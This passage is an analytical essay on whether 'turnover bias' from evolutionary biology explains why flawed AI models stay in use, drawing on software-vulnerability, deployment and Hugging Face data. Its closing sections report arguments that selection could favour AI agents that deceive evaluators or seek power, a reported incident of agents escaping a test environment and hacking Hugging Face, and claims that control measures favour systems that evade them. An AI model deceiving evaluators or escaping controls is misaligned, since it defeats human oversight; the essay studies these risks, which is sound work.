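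The 5% figure is only an illustration, but software gives some idea of realistic rates. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied 5,914 security flaws in 11 open-source projects. They estimated the time between the change that introduced each flaw and the change that fixed it. The times averaged 1,501 days and roughly followed an exponential distribution, the pattern a constant rate produces. This corresponds to about 2% of the remaining flaws being fixed each month. The rate varied by project, from about 4% a month for Chromium, the code behind Google Chrome, to 1% for the network tool Tcpdump.

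The true discovery rates are probably lower, since the data include only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed. A lower rate makes the comparison between old and new models even less fair. At 2% a month, people would have found 11% of flaws after 6 months and 51% after 36, so an old model would have between four and five times as many known flaws as an equally flawed new one. At 5%, it would have about three times as many.

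### A honeymoon for new releases

Evidence suggests that people find flaws even more slowly just after a release. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined vulnerabilities disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008 in 700 releases of 38 popular software products. They compared the time from release to the first disclosed vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first wait was longer in 62% of releases, which they call the honeymoon effect. If a release had many flaws and people found them at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer only about half the time. The median honeymoon was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

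Most reports of ordinary bugs, by contrast, come soon after release. Clark and colleagues therefore doubt that code quality explains the honeymoon, and suggest that attackers first have to become familiar with a system. In support, they found that 77% of first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions. These flaws had gone unnoticed in at least one older version, so they weren't easy to find. The honeymoon was also shorter for flaws in reused code, which attackers had more time to study.

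About a fifth of new releases had no honeymoon because they were vulnerable to a flaw that was already public. When Clark and colleagues included these cases, the median honeymoon fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0.

Their clearest example of how age distorts comparisons is Windows. Microsoft credited its new security process for Windows Vista having only 66 vulnerabilities in its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP. But XP had already been out for six years. In its own first year, XP had 28 known vulnerabilities, fewer than half as many as Vista. Which system looks safer therefore depends on whether one compares their known flaws in the same year or at the same age. XP's lower first-year count doesn't prove that it was safer, because people may have searched harder by the time Vista appeared.

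### Why fixed weights make the list grow

Software can improve with age because developers remove the flaws that people find. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied the operating system OpenBSD over 22 years and the browser Firefox over nine, and found that both became more secure. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code, which suggests that much of the improvement came from repairing old code.

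Developers can't patch a model version's weights the way they patch software, so most known flaws remain as new ones are discovered. The number of known flaws should therefore grow faster with age for a model version than for OpenBSD or Firefox.

Old versions may get repairs late, even where repairs are possible. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,464 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, across six branches that developers maintain for years. Developers fixed the newer branches sooner, while older ones kept unresolved vulnerabilities. The official severity scores had almost no relation to the speed of repair. An older AI model could likewise go unrepaired if its developer improved filters only for new versions.

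It is less clear whether AI models have honeymoons. Users can notice a model's wordiness or flattery on the first day, without the study needed to attack an operating system. Failures that are rare or have to be provoked are more like security vulnerabilities. Discovery rates probably differ a great deal between these kinds of flaw, and a single figure for "flaws known after six months" would hide the difference.

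### A test with survival data

To tell these effects apart, one would have to follow deployments over time and record when each starts and stops using a model version. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with the time until some event, suits this kind of record. Its basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. The probability that a deployment still uses a version after time t is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all times up to t at which some deployment leaves,

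where d is the number that leave at that time and n is the number still under observation just before it.

Suppose that ten deployments adopt a version and two leave after 6 months, so S, the estimated share still using it, is 0.8. The records of three others then end while they are still using it. After 12 months, one of the remaining five leaves, and S becomes 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. Discarding the three incomplete records would give 4/7, or 0.57, which underestimates how long deployments stay.

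Leaving out the slowest cases causes a similar error. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, studied how long software projects take to deal with published vulnerabilities. The median was 34 days, and 20% of cases were still open after 150 days. But to reduce noise they kept only cases that took less than a year, so the real delays are longer. A similar cut-off in a study of AI models would exclude the deployments that take longest to replace flawed models, which are the most important ones to study.

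Length bias arises if the records begin with the deployments in use on a certain day. A deployment that adopted gpt-4-0613 in June 2023 and first appears in the records in January 2026 has already lasted two and a half years. It cannot count as having survived its first six months, because nobody would have recorded it if it had dropped the model by then. Lee and colleagues' formula for such data counts a case at a given age only if it was under observation at that age. They also describe more precise methods, but those require a steady rate of launches, which makes them risky for AI models.

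Comparing the mean service lives of retired models with and without a known flaw is misleading, because longer service allows more time for flaws to be discovered. Suppose again that half of all models serve for 6 months and half for 36, that every model has one flaw, and that people discover 5% of flaws a month. The models whose flaw was discovered during service would have served for 28.9 months on average, and the others for 11.5. Models with known flaws would therefore seem to last two and a half times as long, even though the flaws had no effect on anyone's decisions. The solution is to count a flaw as known only from the date it was discovered, and to compare how quickly deployments leave the model after that date with how quickly they leave others of the same age.

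Lists of known flaws can't show whether older models are worse, because people have had more time to find flaws in the older ones. A fair comparison requires running the same tests on old and new versions. This is easy with open weights, but outsiders can test a hosted model only until the developer turns it off.

The table gives the results that each explanation predicts if it operates alone.

| Explanation | Do deployments leave flawed versions more slowly than sound ones of the same age? | Do older versions fail the same tests more often? |
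|---|---|---|
| Length bias | No | No |
| Slow discovery of flaws | No | No, but more of their failures are already known |
| New launches have fewer flaws | No | Yes |
| People keep flawed versions for longer | Yes | Yes among versions still in service, no among all versions launched |
| Turnover bias, if flawed versions have fewer potential replacements | Yes, but the difference disappears when the number of potential replacements is equal | Yes among versions still in service, no among all versions launched |

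The last two rows differ only in the role of potential replacements, so telling them apart would also require records of when each potential replacement became available to a deployment. If turnover bias is at work, deployments with flawed incumbents should get fewer chances to switch than those with sound incumbents, but should be about as likely to reject a given replacement.

Some of the necessary dates are easier to find for AI models than for software. Przymus and colleagues had to infer when each vulnerability entered the kernel's code, and they had both start and end dates for only about 33,000 of 45,900 combinations of vulnerability and kernel version. A flaw in a model's weights is there from launch, and developers publish most launch and shutdown dates. It is harder to establish when a flaw was discovered, because an announcement like Google's about the wordiness of Gemini 3.5 Flash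 gives only the latest possible date.

The largest gap is in usage data, which the public lifecycle tables leave out. Developers and cloud companies can see which customers call which hosted version, but nobody has a complete record for open-weight models because people can run their copies without telling anyone.

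## Whether the replacement of AI models meets the conditions for turnover bias

Until somebody collects such usage data, the best available check is whether AI models replace one another in the way turnover bias requires. The model of Verin and colleagues depends on four conditions: potential replacements come from the incumbent's own reproduction, the types are nearly equal in value, chance decides which type takes over, and there are enough takeovers for a long-run pattern to appear.

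### Where potential replacements come from

A hosted model has no obvious equivalent of the births that produce mutants. If OpenAI doubles the number of servers that run GPT-5, the new copies are identical to the old ones, so this doesn't create a new model.

New models come from research, and the pace of releases depends heavily on competition. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, September 1, 2026, Meta and Google released new models on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. In IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman says that all the companies are speeding up, and Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at Notre Dame, says that each developer is trying to keep pace with its rivals.

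Anthropic alone released 15 Claude models between February and November 2026, according to endoflife.date. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together launched a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Potential replacements for gpt-4-0613 therefore came out about four times as often, while gpt-4-0613 stayed the same.

An outside supply removes the bias. If c potential replacements reach a population each season, whichever type it contains, the balance between two neutral types becomes

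T₁ × c × ε = T₂ × c × ε,

so T₁ = T₂. The slow type gets no extra time.

The supply of successors differs between kinds of model. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September 2026, Google had released four Gemini Flash models in 106 days, but not Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had expected to release in June. OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, are a more extreme case. OpenAI has released none since January 2024, and even the older text-embedding-ada-002 is still active. This fits the idea that models with few successors last longer, but OpenAI's research priorities could explain the lack of successors, and nothing suggests that the old model's slow reproduction is the cause.

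Most deployments choose their next model from the same developer. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied code changes in which projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Where the project named its new model, only 8% had switched to another developer. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took users from older Sonnets on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many developers' models. A family with few new releases might therefore keep its older models in use for longer, which is the closest that hosted models come to the first condition. But such a family still has to compete with others. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the most-used models on OpenRouter at some point.

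AI models also help to build their successors. According to Anthropic figures cited by 新智元, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude could lead rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If a model's poor research delays its replacement, the model will last longer, as a slow breeder does. However, this depends on the copies that Anthropic uses for research, because copies used elsewhere, such as in a travel agency's chatbot, don't produce new models.

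Open-weight models come closer to meeting the condition, because anyone can fine-tune one (adjust it with further training) or train a smaller model to imitate it. An open-weight model that nobody modifies has no such variants to compete with, but it still competes with models from other developers. By December 2025, Demirer and colleagues counted 75 developers of open models on OpenRouter. A potential replacement for a model inside a medical scanner appears when the manufacturer develops one and, if necessary, gets it approved. The number of scanners already in hospitals has no direct effect on when that happens.

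### What the population is

For a tenfold difference in turnover, the advantage needed to cancel the bias is about 13% in a population of 10 but only 0.12% in a population of 1,000. The advantage needed among AI models therefore depends on what counts as their population.

Versions of a model correspond to types, not individuals, so the number of versions doesn't give the population size, just as the number of species in a forest doesn't give the number of trees. It would therefore be wrong to treat OpenAI's roughly 40 active models as a population of 40, in which an advantage of 3% would cancel the bias.

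Deployments are a better match for individuals, since each has a type (its incumbent model) and can change to another. There are also many of them. Kim matched code changes in 4,544 public projects to official retirements, and those projects are only a small fraction of all deployments. Even in a population of that size, an advantage of 0.025% would cancel the bias.

An organisation that chooses one model for all its deployments makes the population smaller, because a choice that covers 1,000 deployments is still one decision. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms use a single model in any given month, and that most of the others send over 90% of their usage to one model. Biologists allow for similar effects with the *effective population size*, which can be much smaller than the number of individuals. Lanfear et al. (2014) describe it as a measure of the power of genetic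 drift, the influence of chance on which types spread.

With a single decision-maker, though, the biological formulas no longer make sense. If N is 1, both fixation probabilities equal 1, so every mutant takes over as soon as it appears, however bad it is. But the owner of a chatbot can compare two models and reject the worse one.

The balance condition behind the 13% and 0.12% figures still applies with the probability that an owner accepts a switch in place of the probability of fixation. For a tenfold difference in turnover, the bias then disappears if owners are ten times as likely to accept a move to the better model as to the worse one, for example 50% of the time against 5%. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of deployments. If owners choose independently, turnover bias can therefore persist under much stronger selection than the 0.12% figure suggests, but only if owners often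 accept worse models.

### Whether old and new models are nearly equal

Successive versions are sometimes close in quality, and the newer one isn't always better. Artificial Analysis reported in its *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) that Google's May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on some tests than the March version, and that a June update fixed this. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found only a small gain in intelligence from Gemini 4 Carbon to Gemini 4 Neon.

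However, the cost per task fell by about 17% between those two models, so they weren't equal in value. FORSMILE's Japanese newsletter issue *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) gives a similar example from OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work and cost 20% less per token, the unit of text that developers charge for.

In biology, an advantage is a difference in reproductive success, so to compare these price cuts with one, we need to estimate how much they would increase a model's use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a company that hosts a model lowers its price by 1%, use of the model there rises by slightly more than 1%. If customers responded similarly to price differences between models, a 17% price cut would increase use by at least 17%, more than enough to cancel the bias even in a population of ten. This is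 only a rough guide because the estimate comes from different hosts of the same model.

Over longer periods, old and new models differ greatly in price and ability. The lowest price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, while developers of closed models mostly kept charging the launch price for their old models. Abilities have also improved in jumps. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, a programmer's account of the year to November 2026, Willison (2026) calls Claude Opus 4.5 the first model he had used in Anthropic's coding tool that generally got things right by default, and he counts two more such jumps since then.

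Customers with simple tasks may not care about these improvements. Demirer and colleagues used an index of test scores to compare the models people used for different tasks. The average score was 0.51 for programming but only 0.32 for translation, although models above 0.7 were available. Programmers and legal users moved to new versions quickly, while people who used models for trivia and marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite model. For someone who translates a few menus a month, an old model and a new one may be equally good, and the price difference may be a few cents.

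Two slightly different variants of the same open-weight model could also plausibly be nearly equal. A better model in a medical scanner could matter a great deal to patients, but the manufacturer has to weigh that benefit against the cost of testing and approval. The benefit and the cost might happen to balance for a particular product, but there is no reason to expect this in general.

### How much chance decides

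Many replacements of hosted models result from the developer's decisions, not from chance. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. Here the new model's arrival causes the old one's retirement, whereas in the biological model a death makes room for a newcomer.

Developers also make deliberate exceptions. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, partly because many users and researchers find it especially compelling. Customers may also get a new model without deciding to switch, if they use a name that the developer reassigns from one model to another. OpenAI changed the model behind the name chat-latest in June, August and October 2026.

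Customers who do have to choose seldom seem to compare models carefully. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date, and only 4.5% of the matched code changes mentioned a set of tests for the new model. Selection by these customers is therefore weak, but that doesn't make their choices random. At least two thirds of the projects that named a new model stayed with the same developer, typically moving to the successor it recommended. Neutrality would also require a move from the new model to the old one to be as likely as the reverse, which is impossible once the developer has shut the old one down.

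New models also spread too fast for chance to be the main cause. A neutral mutant that eventually takes over does so, on average, in on the order of N generations, where N is the population size. For 1,000 deployments, that would be roughly a thousand rounds of replacement. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that new models on OpenRouter gain users rapidly and that their use stabilises within weeks.

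Chance probably has more influence on open-weight models, because users can go back to an old model and developers cannot force them to switch. Demirer and colleagues call OpenRouter's rankings of the most-used models influential, so a model that gets a few large users early by luck could rise in the rankings and attract others. In regulated products, luck may determine which version is current when the manufacturer finalises a design, but the manufacturer then decides whether to replace it.

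### Too few replacements

Verin and colleagues ran their simulations for up to two million seasons, but a season isn't comparable to a generation of AI models, so it is fairer to compare takeovers. With the simulations' starting values (α = 0.5 and a mutation rate of 0.001), the rare-mutation formula gives one takeover every 2,000 seasons, or about 50 in the first 100,000 seasons. The populations had not gathered at the slow end by then. That took somewhere between 50 and 1,000 takeovers.

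新智元 counted 44 major models released by OpenAI and Anthropic between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and September 22, 2026. Even if each had taken over the whole market in turn, there would have been fewer takeovers than in the early phase of the simulations. A single deployment that adopted every main OpenAI model from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would have switched only about a dozen times, and one that kept GPT-4 until its shutdown would have switched once.

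A pattern appears sooner with fewer types. Suppose all populations in the earlier example start with the type that breeds for one season. After 3,000 seasons, 88% would have the type that breeds for ten, close to the long-run figure of 91%. This is only three times the average wait for the first takeover in a population of one-season breeders. But the example requires the same two types to keep replacing each other at constant rates. The market doesn't return to GPT-4 after its shutdown, and the rate of new releases has changed greatly since 2023.

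Open-weight models can return to use after being replaced, but they have existed for only a few years. The manufacturer of a long-lived product may replace the AI model in it only a few times before the product wears out.

| Condition | Hosted models | Open-weight models | Regulated or long-lived products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential replacements come from the incumbent's reproduction | No, although most customers stay with the same developer | Partly, because people modify existing models | No, the manufacturer develops them |
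| Old and new are nearly equal in value | Rarely, except for simple tasks with low usage | Sometimes, especially between variants of one model | Possible for some products, but not in general |
| Chance decides many replacements | No, developers set shutdown dates and recommend successors | Partly | No, the manufacturer decides |
| Enough replacements have occurred | No | No | No |

### Deployments that rarely review their model

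The argument works better for deployments than for models. If a travel agency reviews its chatbot's model only when a three-year contract comes up for renewal, it has one opportunity to switch in three years, however many models developers release. An agency that reviews its model every month has 36. The number of opportunities therefore depends on the deployment itself, as the first condition requires.

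If each review has a 50% chance of ending in a switch, a model lasts an average of two months in a deployment reviewed monthly and six years in one reviewed every three years.

Suppose 90 deployments have monthly reviews and 10 have three-year reviews, and all of them use the same flawed model when a better one comes out. Each review has a 50% chance of leading to a switch, and the review dates of the 10 are spread evenly over three years. After a year, practically none of the 90 still use the flawed model (90 × 0.5¹² is about 0.02). A third of the 10 have had a review and half of those have switched, so 8.3 remain on average. Deployments with three-year reviews have gone from 10% of those using the flawed model to more than 99%.

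This example isn't yet turnover bias, because the number of slow-reviewing deployments hasn't increased. It becomes turnover bias if deployments can also change how often they review. Suppose that at each review the owner has a 10% chance of switching from monthly reviews to a three-year contract, or the reverse. If all deployments start with monthly reviews, 92% will have a three-year contract after two years, because each has had up to 24 monthly reviews at which to switch and none of the three-year contracts has come up for review. In the long run, a deployment spends 36/37 of its time, or about 97%, under three-year contracts, even though neither arrangement is better.

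This is the strongest case for turnover bias in AI, because it requires only two types and no biological reproduction. To cancel the bias, owners would have to be 36 times as likely to leave a three-year contract at a given review as to enter one. This could easily happen, because most monthly reviews would probably compare models without reconsidering the contract. The bias would disappear if, for example, 2% of monthly reviews led to a three-year contract and 72% of three-year renewals led back to monthly reviews. Organisations also choose contracts for discounts and predictable budgets, which would make three-year contracts common for reasons unrelated to turnover.

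There is better evidence that deployments differ in how quickly they switch. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models have a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, and that most of the traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's traffic figure gives more weight to heavy users, so a thousand small chatbots running on old models would hardly affect it. This may explain why Cawley's report seems to conflict with Kim's finding that most projects leave retired models only after the shutdown.

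Kim's figures also suggest that many projects have no regular reviews of their models and change them only when they have to. If each project reviewed its model at regular intervals and switched at the first review after the developer announced a retirement, the share switching before the shutdown would equal the notice period divided by the interval. Anthropic gave 60 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku, and 14% of the recorded changes came before the shutdown, which implies a review roughly every 14 months. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and 86% came before the shutdown, which also implies about 14 months, though the close match is partly luck. But OpenAI gave six months' notice for a preview version of GPT-4 that could read images, and only 3% came before the shutdown, which would imply a review every 17 years.

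Experience doesn't seem to make projects plan ahead. Among 85 projects that went through at least two model retirements, 73% of the code changes came after the shutdown, both for the first retirement and for later ones, although the typical delay fell from 45 days to 22. The slowest projects are missing from the data, because Kim could study only those that eventually changed their code. Public code changes also don't show how long companies' procurement contracts last.

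More frequent releases could even lead companies to review their models less often, and a company that stops comparing models doesn't benefit when better ones arrive faster. Executives and IT managers already spend a lot of time comparing models' prices and abilities, according to IT之家, and Zhen Lu, who heads the AI company Runpod, calls "model fatigue" a real problem.

Even if users rarely review their choice of a hosted model, its shutdown date limits how long they can keep it. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 after 16 months, when a three-year contract signed at its launch would be less than half over. This limit doesn't apply to users of open-weight models or to many products that run a model on their own hardware.

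Infrequent reviews delay the response when people discover a flaw in a model already in use, but they don't make a deployment more likely to choose a flawed model. Even if the next review always ends in a switch, a deployment reviewed every three years keeps the flawed model for an average of 18 months after the discovery, compared with two weeks for one reviewed monthly.

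## What deliberate choice by developers changes

Mutations arise whether or not an organism needs them, but developers change a model for a reason. They also test the result before release and, if they host the model, can move every customer to the new version on the same day. These practices all weaken turnover bias, but they don't always remove flaws.

### Aim, foresight and wholesale replacement

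Verin and colleagues assume that a mutation is equally likely to make a type slower or faster. To allow for aimed changes, let m₁₂ be the probability that a newcomer in a population of type 1 belongs to type 2, and m₂₁ the probability of the reverse. The long-run balance between two otherwise equal types is then

T₁(1 − α₁)m₁₂ = T₂(1 − α₂)m₂₁.

If type 1 is fast (α₁ = 0) and type 2 is slow (α₂ = 0.9), the slow type loses its tenfold advantage when m₂₁ is ten times m₁₂. If changes only go from slow to fast, there is no balance between the types. A slow population may still last 10,000 seasons before being replaced, as in the earlier example with two types, but the change is never reversed. Producing few mutants then delays the slow type's disappearance but doesn't make it common in the long run.

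Aim also reduces the number of attempts needed for an improvement. Suppose that one blind variant in 1,000 is an improvement. A line of models with 10 variants a year would take about 100 years to produce one, and a line with 100 variants a year would take about 10. If half of all attempts succeed because developers know what they want, the times fall to about ten weeks and one week. The slow line still takes ten times as long, but the gap shrinks from ninety years to about nine weeks, a gap that hardly matters for a model used for a year or two.

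All this applies only to traits the developer is trying to improve. A team that wants a model to program better may pay no attention to flattery. For that team, a flattering variant is as good as a frank one, and which one it releases depends on side effects of the training. A flaw that nobody is trying to fix can therefore be close to neutral even when the models differ greatly in overall quality.

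Developers have foresight, so they can start work on a successor when they hear about a flaw in a model, whereas an organism with a harmful trait doesn't produce more mutants because of it. If developers replace flawed models after 3 months and sound ones after 12, they replace the flawed ones four times as often, so turnover bias works against flawed models.

Foresight can also keep a flawed model in use longer. A developer who expects a much better model in the spring may decide that a repaired version of the current one isn't worth releasing in the winter.

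When a developer replaces every copy of a model at once, the new model doesn't have to spread through births and deaths. A mutant in a biological population does, and a harmful one rarely succeeds if the population is large. By the formulas above, a mutant that is 1% worse than the others in a population of 1,000 has about 4 chances in 100 billion of taking over. A developer can install a model that is 1% worse in 1,000 deployments by reassigning one moving name. The date of the switch doesn't depend on the number of copies or on how often servers start and stop them, so slow reproduction no longer means slow replacement, and a large population no longer protects against bad variants.

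Developers of open-weight models can aim their changes and foresee the results just as well, but they can't replace the copies that others hold.

### Changes among open models

Outsiders can also use open-weight models to see whether changes have a direction. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models for others to use and adapt. Many records name the model that the new one derives from, so the researchers could draw family trees.

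The researchers used each model's metadata, a short text that lists details such as its task, licence and languages, as a stand-in for DNA. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each text, gave more weight to terms that few models use, and calculated how similar the weighted counts were. A score of 1 means the same mix of terms, and 0 means no terms in common. They repeated the comparison with two other measures, and with model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models. This part of the study covered only fine-tuned models. Because 500 models fine-tuned from the same parent form 124,750 pairs of siblings, the researchers compared samples of pairs.

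Related models were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more like each other than like their parent, which random mutation wouldn't produce. If each child has a 20% chance of changing some trait, and each change is different, a child matches its parent 80% of the time but its sibling only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Laufer and colleagues concluded that changes are fast and directed, with siblings departing from their parent in similar ways.

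For a single trait, siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only if over half of the children make the same change. If 20% of children changed, all to the same new value, siblings would match 68% of the time, and parent and child 80%. Only 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, and 23% had a different task. If those rates held in every family, neither trait could explain the result.

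Part of the explanation may be how people and software fill in the records. A fine-tuned model's metadata includes a tag naming its parent, which its siblings share but the parent lacks. Similarly, about 30% of model cards for derived models contain words such as "automatically generated", and two cards written by the same software will look alike whatever the models do.

The evidence from individual traits is stronger. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes between parent and child, and 84% of licence changes followed that order. The figure for tasks was 95%. If the changes were random, no order would fit much more than half of them. Licences moved from restrictive towards permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses, and the licences that most often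 replaced it have no such prohibitions. Models also went from multilingual to English-only, and a child's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's.

This is a problem for applying Verin and colleagues' formula to open models, because the formula assumes that changes are equally common in both directions.

But Laufer and colleagues measured metadata and model cards, not behaviour. Two models with identical records may differ in how often they flatter users or invent facts, and a child model with a new licence may have all its parent's flaws. The family trees include only relationships that developers recorded, and changes to the site's forms can look like changes in the models. So the study shows that people change open models in consistent directions, but those changes may not include removing flaws.

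### Breeding or natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI evolves in a Darwinian way, or soon will, even if developers choose changes deliberately. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI models differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and people copy and imitate the successful ones. Hendrycks stresses that the second condition requires only resemblance, not reproduction, so a model trained from scratch still meets it if its developers reuse an earlier model's design or data.

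His best argument is that competition can leave companies little real choice, even if every company chooses its AI agents deliberately. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so a company that insists on the stricter rule may lose business to one that doesn't. Hendrycks expects these separate decisions to produce agents that deceive people and seek power, though nobody chooses that overall result. He also expects people to let existing AIs do more and more of the work of developing new ones, which would further reduce human influence.

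The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets the minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Their model for AI is domestication, which they define by human control over reproduction. The traits that evolve depend on who is selecting and what they select for. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, so they meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do. But breeders have spent centuries selecting against aggression, and most dogs are friendly, as Boudry (2025) points out in *The Selfish Machine*.

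Boudry also answers the point about competition with the example of airlines. They compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. This is convincing where customers can see the danger, as they can after a plane crash, but people who follow a model's bad advice may not notice that it was bad.

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. They believe that current trends, such as agents that improve and deploy themselves, could lead from the first to the second.

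Their best argument is that domestication worked because breeders selected traits, such as bigger grain or thicker wool, that don't help a plant or a sheep to escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and the human advantage in that ability makes control possible. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that any control that misses some AI systems will favour the ones that can evade it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind.

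Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and PNAS published a condensed version as a letter in July. He agrees that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous but thinks it is much further off. Müller and colleagues had argued that open-weight models have so many users, hobbyists and competitors choosing among them that the result is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced the crop varieties of their time with no common plan and often without thinking about it. Boudry adds that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any human player without making them harder to control.

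The two sides also disagree about how well developers can select AI systems by their behaviour. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems this way, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails dangerously in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 1,000 failures daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also selected on behaviour, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but every copy of a model has the same flaw, while a dog that bites once in 10,000 encounters is a single animal.

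A reader of that essay objected that AI agents running on OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. That incident, in July 2026, makes it harder to claim that developers have complete control. But it was still far from evolution in the wild, which would require escaped agents to make copies of themselves that differ from one another and pass on their differences.

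Hendrycks thinks that competition selects strongly among AI models, and Boudry thinks that developers and customers do. Turnover bias needs weak selection, so it would have little effect if either of them is right. Its conditions are also harder to meet than Lewontin's. Resemblance between old and new models is enough for Hendrycks's argument, but turnover bias requires the supply of new models to depend on how fast the old ones reproduce, which resemblance doesn't ensure.

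Persistent flaws could also result from strong selection. Hendrycks notes that a product can spread because it appears useful even when it isn't. If a flaw makes a model look better to the people choosing between models, they will keep choosing that model.

### Evolution on a tree of designs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out when this would happen if AI systems designed their own successors. Biologists often treat mutation as small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI that designs its successor may change almost everything in one generation. Harris also assumes that the process never returns to an earlier design. He therefore places all possible programs on an infinite branching tree, where each program can arise in only one way and in one generation.

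The programs determine which successors they design, but people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness, f. If y_m(t) is the quantity of program m in generation t, and Q_nm is the probability that m designs n, then

y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t).

The quantity of each new program depends on how many possible parents there are, how much computing power their successors get, and how likely the parents are to design it.

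Nothing in this equation makes fitness rise. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, fitness falls for ever. High fitness today is therefore no guarantee of success. Harris measures long-run success with the *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of program n, and let Z_n(s) be the total quantity of its descendants after s generations. The exponent is

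g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞,

which is the average factor by which the descendants multiply per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A has 3 units of descendants and B has 512. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's descendants eventually make up practically the whole population. A program's exponent can never be higher than its parent's, because everything that descends from the program also descends from the parent.

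Harris needs a further condition, which he calls *η-locking*, for fitness to reach its maximum. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up with fitness close to the highest value that any program can reach.

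Suppose the limit is 2 and η is 0.1. Unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their successors to locked copies each generation, so their numbers multiply by at most 1.8. Locked copies of a program with fitness 1.9 multiply by 1.9. After 100 generations, the ratio of these locked copies to unlocked programs has grown by a factor of about 220, and locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population.

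In Harris's model, locked copies of a program, which never change, take over when people keep giving them computing power. The resulting population looks like the result of turnover bias, but the cause is different, because all programs in the model reproduce once per generation and so have the same generation time. Never changing isn't enough for success either, since locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1 would soon be a negligible share of this population.

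Locking also guarantees less if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can then be so much better than its predecessors that it swamps all their locked copies, even if most of its own successors are useless. With η = 0.1, programs with zero fitness could repeatedly make up nearly 90% of the population.

Harris's result about deception shows how selection could preserve a flaw. He supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one earned by real capability and one by deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. Under η-locking with limited fitness, both parts rise to their maximum, so greater capability doesn't displace deception. If capability can contribute up to 3 and deception up to 2, only a program that is as capable and as deceptive as possible reaches the highest total of 5.

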